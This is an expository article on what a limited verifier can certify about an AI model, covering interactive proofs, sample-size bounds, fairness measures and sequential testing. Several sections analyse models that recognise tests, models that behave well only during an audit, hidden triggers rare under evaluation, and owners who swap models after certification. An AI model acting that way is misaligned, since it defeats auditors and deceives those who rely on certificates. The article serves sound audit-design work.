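# What a limited verifier can certify about an AI system that may behave differently under test

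## The verifier, the system and the certificate

Certifying an AI system means giving other people grounds to rely on a claim about it, such as that it seldom produces anything harmful. The claim mostly comes from the company that holds the system. The verifier tends to have less money and time than that company, and may be less skilled than the system itself. Computer scientists have studied this imbalance since the 1980s, mostly without AI in mind, and they know fairly precisely what a weak verifier can establish about a strong party it has no reason to trust.

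Suppose an auditor can run only 3,000 tests of a language model. The company that holds the model claims that at most 0.1% of its uses end in a harmful output. In each test, the auditor enters a request, reads the answer and decides whether it is harmful. If the true rate is exactly 0.1% and the requests resemble those of ordinary users, the expected number of harmful answers is three. The auditor may find one, six or none, and must then decide whether to sign a certificate.

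The auditor in this case is the *verifier*, which is trusted but has limited resources. The company is the *owner*. The *prover* is whoever tries to convince the verifier, and it is untrusted but has more resources. In an audit, the prover can be the owner, or the AI system itself when it answers questions about its own work. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) give the auditor and the model owner these roles in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, and argue that the owner can reasonably do most of the work. The owner benefits from a favourable result because it may need the certificate to deploy the model or sell access to it, and a large AI company can run and judge far more tests than any one auditor. The arrangement only makes sense if the auditor can use the owner's work without trusting the owner, and most of the mathematics is there to make that possible.

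### What the verifier lacks

The figure of 3,000 combines several budgets that can run out separately. A *query* is an input that the verifier chooses and the model answers. A *sample* is a random draw from some distribution of inputs, such as the conversations people have with a chatbot. Couteau and colleagues count the two separately because the effort they take differs so much. Real conversations can be hard to collect, while a generator can easily produce artificial requests. Queries also give the verifier more power because, as Goldreich (2016) points out in *Notes for the first lecture in a course on Property Testing*, only a verifier who chooses the inputs can choose related ones. For example, an auditor can put the same request in two wordings and compare the answers.

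Judging the answers may cost more than getting them, especially when it takes an expert. Two careful judges can also disagree, which Couteau and colleagues describe as common where safety, ethics or cultural appropriateness is at stake. The verifier may also not be capable enough to judge the answers. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives the example of a trusted AI system that cannot solve a programming task but must decide whether a stronger, untrusted system has solved it.

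Computing time also limits what a verifier can check, since a verifier with a laptop cannot redo what a data centre did. Another limit is access to the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Access lets a verifier run the model in private and check that the file hasn't changed since last week, rather than seeing only inputs and outputs.

### What the certificate promises

A certification procedure must meet two conditions. *Completeness* means that when the claim is true and the prover defends it honestly, the verifier accepts with probability at least 2/3. *Soundness* means that when the claim is far from true, the verifier rejects with probability at least 2/3, whatever the prover does. If the claim is false but nearly true, the verifier may accept or reject.

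These probabilities come from the verifier's own random choices, and soundness does not assume that the prover is honest. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) stresses that the verifier need not trust the machine it deals with, or even know what it is. It has to trust only the randomness of its own coin tosses.

If the auditor decides beforehand to sign when at most five of the 3,000 answers are harmful, the auditor will sign about 92% of the time if the true rate is 0.1%, as the owner claims, and about 12% of the time if it is 0.3%. The chances of wrongly refusing to sign (about 8%) and wrongly signing (about 12%) are both well below 1/3, so the rule is complete for the owner's claim and sound against rates of 0.3% and above. At a true rate of 0.2%, the auditor signs about 45% of the time, which is allowed because neither completeness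 nor soundness applies to rates between 0.1% and 0.3%. These figures assume that the tests are independent random draws from real use and that the model answers them as it would answer anyone.

Hammond and Adam-Day bound the two error probabilities separately and require only that the bounds add up to less than 1. This rules out guessing, because a verifier that ignores the evidence and accepts with probability p rejects true claims with probability 1 − p and accepts false ones with probability p, which add up to 1.

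An error of 1/3 would be a poor basis for a certificate, but the number is arbitrary. The verifier can reduce the error by repeating the whole procedure with fresh random choices and taking the majority result. Three runs reduce it to 26%, and eleven reduce it to 12%. Goldreich gives the general rule that the error shrinks exponentially in the number of runs t, as exp(−Ω(t)). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent trials, limits the error to exp(−t/18), so 125 runs are enough for an error below one in a thousand.

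The verifier needs fewer runs when a true claim, honestly defended, always passes. It can then reject a claim after a single failed run and accept only if every run passes. If a false claim passes one run with probability 1/2, it passes all k runs with probability 1/2^k, which is below one in a thousand for ten runs.

Repetition requires more tests, though, and an auditor limited to 3,000 tests cannot repeat a 3,000-test procedure. Repetition also does not correct an error that all the runs share. If the test requests differ from real users' requests in a way that matters, all 125 runs will be wrong in the same way.

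A certificate of this sort covers a rate, from which a verifier can infer little about any one answer. *Self-Proving LLMs* (Gozon and Tian, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, illustrates the difference with a patient who knows that a medical procedure kills one person in a hundred but cares more about whether it will kill her. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a model that handles ten million requests a day can do harm ten thousand times a day without violating its certificate.

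### Where the methods come from

*Property testing* deals with objects too large to read. The tester looks at a small part of the object and decides whether it has some property or is far from every object that has it, where distance is the share of places one would have to change. If the tester also had to detect objects that only narrowly lack the property, a small number of readings would seldom be enough. Goldreich explains, for example, that deciding exactly whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones requires reading every bit. *Polynomial Property Testing* (2025), a survey of the field, begins by comparing property testing to an opinion poll, where the number of people to ask depends on the accuracy one wants and not on the size of the country. The field dates from the 1990s. One of its founding works, *Property Testing and its connection to Learning and Approximation*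 by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron, gives the tester random samples and, in some cases, queries of its own choice. An AI model fits the scheme because one can think of it as an enormous table of inputs and outputs that nobody ever writes out.

Unlike a property tester, which works alone, the verifier in an *interactive proof* can question a powerful prover. The prover may be lying, so the verifier asks questions it cannot predict. Goldwasser and colleagues, who introduced the idea in 1985, contrast proofs that can be written down in a book with proofs that can be explained in class. A book has to answer every possible question in advance because its readers can't interrupt, as students can.

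Gozon and Tian give a standard example. The prover claims that two graphs, networks of points and lines, differ in structure, so that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the graphs, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which graph it started from. If the structures differ, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy gives no information about the coin toss, so the prover will be right half the time, however powerful it is. The chance that a false claim passes twenty rounds is less than one in a million, and the verifier never has to work out how the graphs compare. The coin toss must stay secret, because a prover who saw it would know the answer. László Babai proposed a related model in the same year, the Arthur-Merlin game, in which the prover sees all the verifier's coin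 tosses, so this protocol would not work there.

In *delegated computation*, a verifier hands off work it could do itself, given time, and wants to check the result with much less effort than doing the work would take. In 1991 Babai, Fortnow, Levin and Szegedy imagined a single reliable PC monitoring "a herd of supercomputers" running unreliable software. Walfish and Blumberg start from that picture in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them* and explain why the obvious alternatives are inadequate. Running the job on several machines helps only if the machines fail independently, and spot checks catch only errors that are fairly frequent.

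*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017; first published in 2008) adapted interactive proofs to this purpose. Earlier theory had mostly let the honest prover do an infeasible amount of work, but in this protocol the honest prover's work is feasible. For computations that split well into parallel parts, the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input. Soundness still holds against a cheating prover with unlimited computing power. One of the paper's examples is the volunteer search for Mersenne primes, a rare kind of prime number, where a volunteer can falsely report that a range of numbers contains none.

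In AI, delegation can prove that a certain model produced a certain answer, but this leaves open whether the answer does harm. Couteau and colleagues observe that work on verifiable machine learning has concentrated on such proofs about computations and has mostly neglected statistical claims about the models. Their approach combines property testing with interactive proofs. In an *interactive proof of proximity*, the verifier reads a small part of an object and questions a prover to check whether the object is close to having a given property. Goldreich (2026), in *A digest of the work of Rothblum, Vadhan, and Wigderson (2013)*, defines it with the same two thresholds of 2/3. He writes that one can arrive at this kind of proof either by restricting what the verifier of an interactive proof may read or by giving a property tester a prover to question.

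### Four kinds of subject

The value of a certificate depends on the kind of system the verifier is testing. The easiest system to certify is a fixed function that behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. It gives each input the same answer, or the same probability of each possible answer, regardless of who asks or what came before. Completeness and soundness then hold in full, and if the auditor draws the 3,000 requests at random from real use, the certificate covers real use as long as people keep using the model in the same way.

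A model can also be a fixed function and still behave differently on inputs that look like tests, since the definitions let a function depend on its input in any way. For example, a model might do no harm on requests phrased like examination questions and do harm on 2% of the rest. If all the auditor's requests are phrased like examination questions, the model passes all 3,000 tests. The resulting certificate is sound for the *test distribution*, the inputs the system meets under evaluation, but extending it to the *deployment distribution*, the inputs the system meets in real use, gives a result that is wrong by a factor of twenty.

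The auditor can still make that inference if the tests are a random sample of real requests, because then no feature of the input distinguishes a test from a real request. Tests that closely imitate real requests may not be enough. For a fixed function, the harm rates under two distributions can differ by as much as the *total variation distance* between the distributions, which is the largest gap in the probability they assign to any set of inputs. A distance of 1% therefore allows a difference ten times the harm rate that the owner claims. Couteau and colleagues state that their protocols do not certify this distance when an audit runs on artificial data.

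Memory makes certification harder, because a system that keeps notes between requests, or answers all 3,000 in one long conversation, can make each answer depend on the earlier ones. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser's *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols* distinguishes a source whose answers are all fixed before the questioning starts from a prover that chooses them during the questioning. In the extreme case, a system behaves well for its first 3,000 answers and badly afterwards. Even testing it on genuine user requests would not expose it, and the auditor would certify a harm rate that held only during the test. A system is *strategic* if its answers may depend on what the verifier has already asked, or on whether anybody is testing it.

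Interactive proofs are sound against provers who adapt, but the subject of the claim is fixed. Two graphs, for example, do not change when a verifier asks about them. When the system under audit adapts, the verifier has no fixed object to compare the answers with. Goldwasser and colleagues point to a similar weakness in methods where the verifier reads a few places in a long written proof. Those methods need a guarantee that the proof cannot change once the reading has begun, which seems hard to get over a network. An auditor who reaches a model only through the owner's servers has much the same problem.

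If a system has memory, the auditor can certify only what happened in the session, namely that these were the 3,000 answers it gave. The auditor can certify more by wiping the memory before every request, since the same function then answers each one. *Interactive Proofs with Space Bounded Provers* (Kilian and Rubinfeld, 1992) covers the case in between, where some memory remains. It models a prover that can carry s bits from one question to the next as a collection of 2^s fixed functions with rules for switching among them. Ten bits already make 1,024 functions, but a verifier who knows the limit in advance can allow for it by asking more questions.

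An owner who can replace the model defeats all of this, even if every version of the model is a fixed function with no memory. The owner might learn the auditor's questions and train a new version on them before it answers. In the protocols that Walfish and Blumberg survey, a prover who knows the queries beforehand can easily fool the verifier. Couteau and colleagues assume a model that stays fixed from before the auditor collects the data, and write that an owner who changes it after learning the audit set "falls outside the framework". Or the owner might answer honestly, collect the certificate and then put a different model into service. The certificate remains true of the model that gave the answers, but a customer cannot tell whether that is the model now on offer unless the owner had to make a *commitment* beforehand and somebody checks later answers against it. A commitment is a short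 value that fixes the model without revealing it.

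## Stating a claim that a limited number of checks can settle

An auditor cannot test an owner's statement that "our chatbot is harmless" until it is made more precise. Couteau and colleagues turn such statements into numbers by fixing a distribution D of inputs, a model M, and a rule φ that assigns 1 or 0 to each pair of an input x and the model's answer M(x). The owner then claims a figure for the average of φ(x, M(x)) over inputs drawn from D, which is the probability that a random input gets a 1. For the auditor with 3,000 tests, D is the requests of ordinary users, φ is 1 for a harmful answer, and the owner claims an average of at most 0.001.

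The rule can be a computer program, a panel of doctors reading medical advice, or an experiment that measures how well people understand a text the model wrote. In every case the auditor has to find the share of ones, and some protocols let the owner do most of that work.

### From evaluation criteria to averages

Many common criteria can be expressed as one such average or a few. Accuracy requires one, with φ equal to 1 when the model's prediction differs from the correct label. The rates of harmful and useful answers require one each, and it makes sense to certify them together because a model that refuses every request has a harm rate of zero without being useful.

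Ratings are not yes-or-no, so the auditor has to convert them. Suppose judges give each answer zero to five stars. For each answer, the auditor draws a whole number from 1 to 5 at random and records a 1 if the answer has at least that many stars, and a 0 otherwise. A three-star answer gets a 1 if the number is 1, 2 or 3, which happens with probability 3/5. Over many answers, the share of ones approaches the average rating divided by five.

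Other criteria involve conditional rates, and a conditional rate is a ratio of two averages:

Pr[E | C] = Pr[E and C] / Pr[C]

A model that states probabilities is *calibrated* at 70% if the events to which it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. If it gives that score to a tenth of all inputs, then 7% of all inputs should both have the score and turn out positive. An auditor can check this with two averages, the share of inputs that have the score and the share that both have it and turn out positive. If the model gives many different scores, the auditor can group them into bins and compare the average score in each bin with the average outcome.

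Checking fairness between two groups usually means comparing two conditional rates, which takes four averages. *Statistical parity* holds when a model selects the same share of both groups. *Equal opportunity* requires equal shares only among people whose correct label is positive, such as borrowers who would repay a loan. *Equalized odds* requires equal shares both among people with positive labels and among people with negative labels, so it takes eight averages.

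Robustness fits the scheme if each test input is a pair, an original and a slightly altered copy, and φ equals 1 when the model treats them differently.

### The tolerance gap

An auditor who works from a sample cannot certify that an average is exactly 0.1%. If two models' answers differ on one input in ten million, they will give identical answers in 3,000 random tests with a probability of at least 99.97%, so the auditor must accept both with almost the same probability. But an exact claim can be true of one model and false of the other, and the auditor would then have to accept the first with probability at least 2/3 and the second with probability at most 1/3. By the same reasoning, no test with s samples can separate two models that differ on less than 1/(3s) of the distribution, which is about 0.01% for 3,000 samples.

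In the definition Couteau and colleagues use, completeness applies when the true average is within ε_c of the claimed one, and soundness applies when it is more than ε_f away. The *tolerance gap* is the difference between these thresholds, g = ε_f − ε_c. For a claim of the form "at most 0.1%", only an excess over 0.1% counts as distance. The auditor who accepts at 0.1% and rejects at 0.3% has ε_c = 0 and a gap of 0.2 percentage points.

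Often ε_c should be above zero, because the owner also has only an estimate of the rate. An owner who ran 100,000 tests and found 100 harmful answers knows the rate to within about 0.02 percentage points. If completeness covered only rates of 0.1% or less, that owner would have no assurance of passing, even if honest and careful.

The standard definition of a property tester required it to accept perfect objects but not nearly perfect ones, until Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld (2004), in *Tolerant Property Testing and Distance Approximation*, extended the requirement to both. Meeting the extended requirement can take more queries. Ron (2025), in *Let's Try to Be More Tolerant*, describes a quick test of whether a long list is in increasing order. The test picks a few entries at random and looks up each one by binary search, which starts in the middle and halves the range at each step. A sorted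 list always passes. But if the list is in order except that its largest entry sits in the middle, the search fails for half the entries, although moving one entry would repair the list. Fischer and Fortnow (2006), in *Tolerant Versus Intolerant Testing for Boolean Properties*, constructed properties that a tester can check with a constant number of queries, but not if it must also accept objects that nearly have them.

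Averages do not have this problem, because the sample average estimates how far the truth is from the claim.

### Rates within small groups

An auditor needs much more precise data to estimate a conditional rate when the condition is rare. Suppose 2% of the applicants a hiring model assesses belong to some group, and the model selects 30% of that group. Then 0.6% of all applicants are both in the group and selected. If the auditor estimates this joint rate at 0.7%, only 0.1 points too high, the group's selection rate comes out as 0.7/2, or 35%. Dividing by 0.02 multiplies the error by fifty, so the auditor must know the joint rate to within 0.1 points to know the group's selection rate to within 5 points.

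That assumes the auditor knows the group's share exactly. If the share is also an estimate and both figures are off by 0.1 points, the selection rate can come out as 0.7/1.9, or 37%. To keep the error below 5 points, both figures must be accurate to within about 0.07 points.

A random sample of 3,000 applicants contains about 60 members of the group, which gives a margin of error of about 12 points at the usual 95% confidence. A margin of 5 points requires about 320 members, and so a random sample of about 16,000 applicants. An auditor who can draw applicants directly from the group needs only about 320 applicants.

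New York City's rules for hiring software also use a 2% cut-off. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) requires a yearly audit that compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. The auditor may leave a category out of the comparison if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify this and still publish the category's selection rate and number of applicants. A share is an odd basis for the exemption, since the margin of error depends on the number of people. The auditor could leave out a category of 10,000 people if they were 1% of a million applicants, but not a category of thirty if they were 3% of a thousand.

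*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a measure that takes the number of people into account. It counts only the part of a disparity that sampling noise cannot explain, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval. If the group's selection rate is 10 points below everyone else's and the margin of error is 5 points, the score is 5. If the group has only 60 members and the margin is 12 points, the same gap scores zero because the interval includes zero. This protects an owner from having to correct disparities that are only noise. The measure would be a risky basis for a certificate, because an owner could improve an unfair model's score by supplying less data.

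### Claims about every input

"No request makes the model explain how to build a bomb" is a different kind of claim from "at most 0.1% of requests do". A single exception makes the first claim false, however unlikely that exception is under D, so there is no tolerance gap.

There are also far too many possible inputs to search. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 requests of 100 tokens. Suppose exactly one of these N requests produces the forbidden answer, each is equally likely to be the one, and the answers to the others give no hint of which it is. An auditor who makes q queries then finds it with probability q/N, however the auditor chooses them. With a billion queries, that probability is about 10^−461.

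The owner could settle the matter by producing a bad request, but an owner who wants a certificate has no reason to do so and may not know of one. If no bad request exists, the owner cannot prove that with any single answer.

A test that finds no harmful answers supports an upper bound on the rate at which the model gives them. A model that answers one request in 30,000 harmfully will give no harmful answers in 3,000 random tests about 90% of the time. A request that almost nobody would send by chance can also become common once someone finds it and posts it online.

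The same distinction applies to robustness. Suppose each image has 1,000 permitted alterations, exactly one of which changes an image classifier's answer. An auditor who picks alterations at random will measure a failure rate of 0.1% and can correctly certify it, but an attacker who picks the one that changes the answer will succeed on every image. Couteau and colleagues therefore describe their robustness criterion as average-case, under the distribution of alterations specified in the claim.

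Guarantees against every alteration come from mathematical analysis of the model's weights, not from sampling its answers. *FairProof* (2024) applies such analysis to individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar decisions. Its algorithm computes a lower bound on how fair the model is for a given person's data, and a cryptographic proof shows, without revealing the model, that the owner computed the bound correctly. The certificate covers untested changes, but only around that one input.

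### Choosing a distance

For a harm rate, the distance between the claim and the truth is the difference between two percentages. A criterion like statistical parity has several reasonable distances, and which system counts as fairer can depend on the choice. Couteau and colleagues give two: the difference between the groups' selection rates, and 1 minus the ratio of the lower rate to the higher. Doubling both rates doubles the difference but doesn't change the ratio, while adding the same amount to both changes the ratio but not the difference, as *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* explains for health risks.

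Scanlan (2014), in *Race and Mortality Revisited*, compares four hypothetical employers. The ratios below divide the disadvantaged group's rate by the advantaged group's.

| Employer | Advantaged group hired | Disadvantaged group hired | Difference (points) | Ratio of hiring rates | Ratio of rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 9% | 11 | 0.45 | 1.14 |
| B | 40% | 22.6% | 17.4 | 0.57 | 1.29 |
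| C | 70% | 51% | 19 | 0.73 | 1.63 |
| D | 80% | 63.4% | 16.6 | 0.79 | 1.83 |

An auditor who tolerates a difference in hiring rates of up to 12 points would certify only employer A, while one who requires a ratio of at least 0.75 would certify only D. If the auditor uses the ratio of rejection rates instead, A is the closest to parity and D the furthest.

The choice of measure can also determine whether an inequality appears to be shrinking or growing. In *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities*, Harper, King and colleagues (2010) compared prostate cancer death rates among black and white men in the United States between 1990 and 2005. Rates fell in both groups. The difference between them shrank by 26%, from 42.3 to 31.3 deaths per 100,000, but the ratio rose from 2.18 to 2.38. Harper and colleagues argue that using the ratio alone amounts to taking the moral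 position that equality matters regardless of how many people die.

Scanlan rejects this. He generated all four employers' figures from the same two bell curves of applicant scores, half a standard deviation apart, and changed only the cut-off for hiring. He thinks there is one fact about how biased each employer is, and that a measure that ranks them differently is defective. He would estimate the distance between the underlying curves instead. This is a good objection if the auditor wants to know what caused the gap. But it depends on the curves having roughly the assumed shape, which he admits is rarely certain. A certificate may instead cover what happens to applicants, and somebody still has to choose between the two.

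Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, point out that equality can be reached by making everyone worse off. An employer who hires nobody, for example, has perfect parity. One alternative they discuss is to require that everyone reach some minimum. An auditor could apply this to groups by using the same averages to certify that each group's selection rate is above a floor. Property testing suggests another distance, the share of all outcomes that would have to change to reach parity. A small group's disparity adds little to this distance. If a group makes up 2% of applicants and its selection rate is 10 points too low, changing 0.2% of all decisions is enough.

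Regulators have mostly chosen ratios. New York's audits report each category's selection rate divided by that of the most selected category. The usual test in US employment law has been the four-fifths rule. According to *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), the rule is that a protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. All four of Scanlan's employers would fail this test, though D would fail only narrowly. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the federal guidelines on disparate impact, which contain the rule, are unconstitutional. The National Law Review reported in July that the guidelines' withdrawal was planned but not yet issued, and that the underlying statute was unchanged.

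### What to fix before testing

The auditor and the owner have to agree on all of this before anyone draws the test inputs. If the owner could choose afterwards among ten independent criteria, each with a 12% chance of a false pass, they would have a 72% chance of finding at least one false pass to report.

The claim needs to specify the distribution of inputs, including the exact generator if the inputs are artificial, and the version of the model with its settings. The rule φ has to include whatever its result depends on: the source of the correct labels, the judges and their instructions, the groups, the score bins or the distribution of alterations. The claim also needs a distance, the two thresholds and the permitted probabilities of error. Changing the generator, the model or the rule makes a new claim, which needs a new certificate.

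A complete claim about the chatbot could read: "At most 0.1% of the requests that users send to version 4.1 under its standard settings in March receive an answer that two of three trained judges, following the published instructions, mark as harmful. The auditor will accept this claim with probability at least 90% if it is true, and reject it with probability at least 85% if the rate is 0.3% or more."

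## How many tests a claim needs without help

An auditor without the owner's help has to draw the inputs, collect the answers and judge them alone. The number of tests needed depends mainly on how rare failures are and what the auditor already knows about where to look for them.

### Counting clean tests

Suppose a model fails on a share ε of inputs and the auditor draws m inputs independently. Each test comes out clean with probability 1 − ε, so all m come out clean with probability (1 − ε)^m. If the auditor wants such a model to slip through with probability at most η, the condition is

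(1 − ε)^m ≤ η, which means m ≥ ln(1/η) / (−ln(1 − ε)).

For small ε the denominator is almost equal to ε, so m is about ln(1/η)/ε. At 95% confidence η is 1/20, and ln 20 is nearly 3. As a rule of thumb, then, after m clean tests the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/m.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
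|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

The auditor with 3,000 tests can therefore only just rule out a rate of one in a thousand. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take more than two and a half years at 3,000 tests a day.

An auditor who requires 3,000 tests without a harmful answer will nearly always turn away an honest owner whose model has a true harm rate of exactly 0.1%, because such a model passes only 5% of the time. To pass nine times in ten, the model would need a true rate of about 0.0035%, almost thirty times lower than the certified rate. The auditor can reduce that ratio by allowing a few harmful answers, but this takes more tests. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence while allowing up to five harmful answers takes about 10,500 tests, and a model then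 passes nine times in ten if its true rate is 0.03%.

### Rates near one half

Tests are much less informative when the rate being measured is far from zero. If a model answers half of all questions correctly, its score on m tests typically differs from one half by about 1/(2√m). To distinguish two rates that differ by g, the auditor needs this error to be smaller than g, so m must grow as 1/g². Halving g quadruples the number of tests needed, while halving ε in the table only doubles it.

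If the auditor puts the cut-off halfway between the two rates, then by Hoeffding's inequality 2 ln(1/η)/g² tests are enough, wherever the rates lie. For a gap of one percentage point (g = 0.01) and a 5% chance of each error (η = 0.05), that is about 60,000 tests.

Telling two failure rates apart takes fewer tests when failures are rare, because the measured rate varies less from sample to sample. 3,000 tests are enough for the auditor who accepts at a failure rate of 0.1% and rejects at 0.3%. Separating 50% from 50.2%, which is the same gap, would take about 400,000 tests with the same error probabilities.

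### Choosing the questions

An auditor can choose each question based on the earlier answers. This greatly reduces the number of tests needed for some models, but hardly reduces it for the worst ones.

Suppose each possible input belongs to a trigger set S with probability ε, independently of the others. A safe model and a triggered model give the same answers outside S, but the triggered model gives harmful answers inside it. The auditor does not know which inputs are in S.

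The auditor's first question lies in S with probability ε. If it lies outside S, the auditor gets the answer the safe model would have given and learns only that S does not contain this input. The coins for the other inputs are independent, so the next question also lies in S with probability ε, and the same holds for each later question as long as all earlier ones lay outside S. Summing these probabilities shows that at least one of m questions lies in S with probability at most mε.

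Until a question hits S, the auditor sees exactly what the safe model would have shown. The probability of rejecting the triggered model can therefore exceed the probability of rejecting the safe one by at most mε. Completeness limits the auditor to rejecting the safe model with probability 1/3. Soundness requires rejecting the triggered model with probability at least 2/3 for every such set S, and so also on average over the coin tosses. Hence mε must be at least 1/3, and

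m ≥ 1/(3ε).

The argument works only if S contains close to a fraction ε of the test distribution, which is nearly certain as long as no single request makes up much of that distribution.

The auditor needs at least 334 questions when the rate ε is one in a thousand, and at least 333,334 when it is one in a million. Random sampling hits S with probability 2/3 after about 1.1/ε questions, so choosing questions cleverly could reduce the number needed by a factor of about three at most. An auditor who never rejects a safe model can't reduce it at all, because m different questions hit S with probability exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^m, however the auditor chooses them.

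No model could store a coin toss for every input, so Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, instead uses a random polynomial with m coefficients. The polynomial turns each input into a number, and the input belongs to S if the number is small enough. The polynomial's values at any m different inputs are independent, so a verifier who asks m questions cannot distinguish the results from real coin tosses. A program can still compute the polynomial quickly.

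### When the trigger is more common in use

So far the failure rate has been the same in the tests and in real use. Srivastava also considers a trigger that is rare under test and common in deployment, and an auditor who only draws random inputs from the test distribution. The result uses four quantities:

- m is the number of inputs the auditor draws.
- ε is an upper limit on the probability that a test input contains the trigger.
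- δ is a lower limit on the probability that an input in real use contains it.
- L is the difference in average harm between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The auditor wants to estimate the average harm in real use. Whatever method the auditor adopts, there is a model for which the expected error is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

The proof again compares a safe model with a triggered one. Their average harm in real use differs by at least δL, so an estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint is off by at least δL/2. With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, the tests contain no trigger and the two models give the same results. If the auditor is equally likely to face either model, the estimate therefore falls on the wrong side with probability at least (1 − ε)^m/2. Multiplying this probability by the minimum error of δL/2 gives the bound.

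For example, suppose that 30% of real inputs contain the trigger but only one test input in 100,000 does, and that the model always does harm when it meets the trigger and never otherwise. Then δ = 0.3, L = 1 and ε = 0.00001. With m = 10,000, all the tests miss the trigger with probability 0.905, so the expected error is at least 0.075 × 0.905, or about 0.068. The true harm rate is either zero or 30%, and after 10,000 tests the auditor's estimate is still off by at least 6.8 percentage points on average for at least one of the two models. The actual error is larger than this bound, because the auditor's best compromise after a clean run is to report a harm rate of about 14%, which gives an expected error of 14 points for either model. The bound falls to 0.028 after 100,000 tests and below 0.004 after 300,000, which is 3/ε.

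A model that recognises tests could have such a trigger, but the mismatch can also arise by accident. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car whose makers tested it on very few snowy roads. A driver in a snowy region drives on such roads on almost every trip.

For auditors who choose their questions, Srivastava's bound on the expected error is (εL/4)(1 − mε), with ε where the other bound has δ. With the same numbers, it is about two millionths. This bound is much weaker because a set of inputs chosen by coin tosses contains, on average, a share ε of any distribution, including the inputs of real use. A trigger can be common in use and still rare for an auditor who may ask anything only if it depends on something the auditor lacks, such as a cryptographic key.

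These bounds are worst cases over all possible models. Srivastava notes that they do not imply typical trained models behave this way. The coin tosses give S as little pattern as possible, so the bounds weaken if the auditor knows of a pattern, such as similar requests tending to fail together or failures occurring only on certain topics.

How much this helps depends on how precise the knowledge is. Suppose failures make up 0.1% of all requests, and the auditor knows that they all fall within one topic that accounts for 2% of requests. The failure rate within the topic is then 5%, and 59 clean tests on that topic give 95% confidence, compared with 2,995 tests on requests in general. If the auditor knows only that the failures fall within one of fifty such topics, running 59 tests on each takes 2,950 tests, almost as many as testing requests in general.

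### Stopping early

An auditor who has fixed the number of tests, m, in advance may want to stop early after seeing the first 500 results. If the auditor requires a run with no failures, stopping at the first failure is harmless and saves a lot of work on bad models. A model that fails 2% of the time takes 50 tests on average to produce its first failure, while a model that passes needs all 2,995.

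With ordinary statistical methods, an auditor who stops testing once the results look good enough has another chance of a false pass each time they check the data. If they can keep checking forever, they are certain to get one eventually.

Abraham Wald's sequential test of 1945 avoids this problem. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) describes its modern form, which uses *e-values*. An e-value is a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. It is like the payout from a one-dollar bet against the hypothesis, at odds that are fair or worse.

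Suppose the auditor will sign only with good evidence that the harm rate is below 0.3%. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against the hypothesis that the rate is 0.3% or more. Each answer multiplies the stake by the probability of that answer if the harm rate were 0.1%, divided by its probability if the rate were 0.3%. A harmless answer multiplies the stake by 0.999/0.997, or about 1.002, and a harmful one divides it by three. If the true rate is 0.3%, the average multiplier is 0.997 × (0.999/0.997) + 0.003 × (1/3) = 1, so the stake does not grow on average, and at higher rates it shrinks on average.

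The auditor signs when the stake reaches 20 dollars. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a fair or losing game ever multiplies the stake by 20 is at most 1/20. This bound covers the whole game, so the auditor may check after every answer and stop at any time without raising the chance of a false pass above 5%. A run with no harmful answers reaches 20 dollars after 1,495 answers, and each harmful answer adds about 550 more. If the true rate of harmful answers is 0.1%, the auditor will need about 3,300 tests on average.

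### Hunting for weak subgroups

In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of bet for an auditor who searches for a model's weak points. They note that practitioners often test only 10 to 50 cases and decide as they go what to try next and when to stop. These tests cannot measure average performance because the tester deliberately looks for hard cases.

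The auditor tests two opposing hypotheses. The *model's hypothesis* is that the model reaches a required score in every subgroup above a certain size, for example 5% of inputs or more. The *auditor's hypothesis* is that the auditor's strategy will settle on a subgroup with a lower score within m observations. If the bets against the model's hypothesis pay off, the auditor has found a failure. If the bets against the auditor's hypothesis pay off, the model has passed this audit.

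The auditor can report a failure at any time, but Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully declare a pass before the budget m is used up. Until then, an auditor who is about to find the weak subgroup may have seen the same results as one who never will. A test that often declared an early pass when the auditor would never find the subgroup would therefore do so equally often when the auditor was about to find it.

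They tried the method on 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics from GPQA. They simulated which questions a model weak in chemistry would get right. The most degraded version got between 25% and 40% of chemistry questions right, depending on the level of the questions, and the mildest got between 60% and 77%. In biology and physics, every version reached the required 85%. Each audit could use up to 250 observations, and they ran each setting 100 times.

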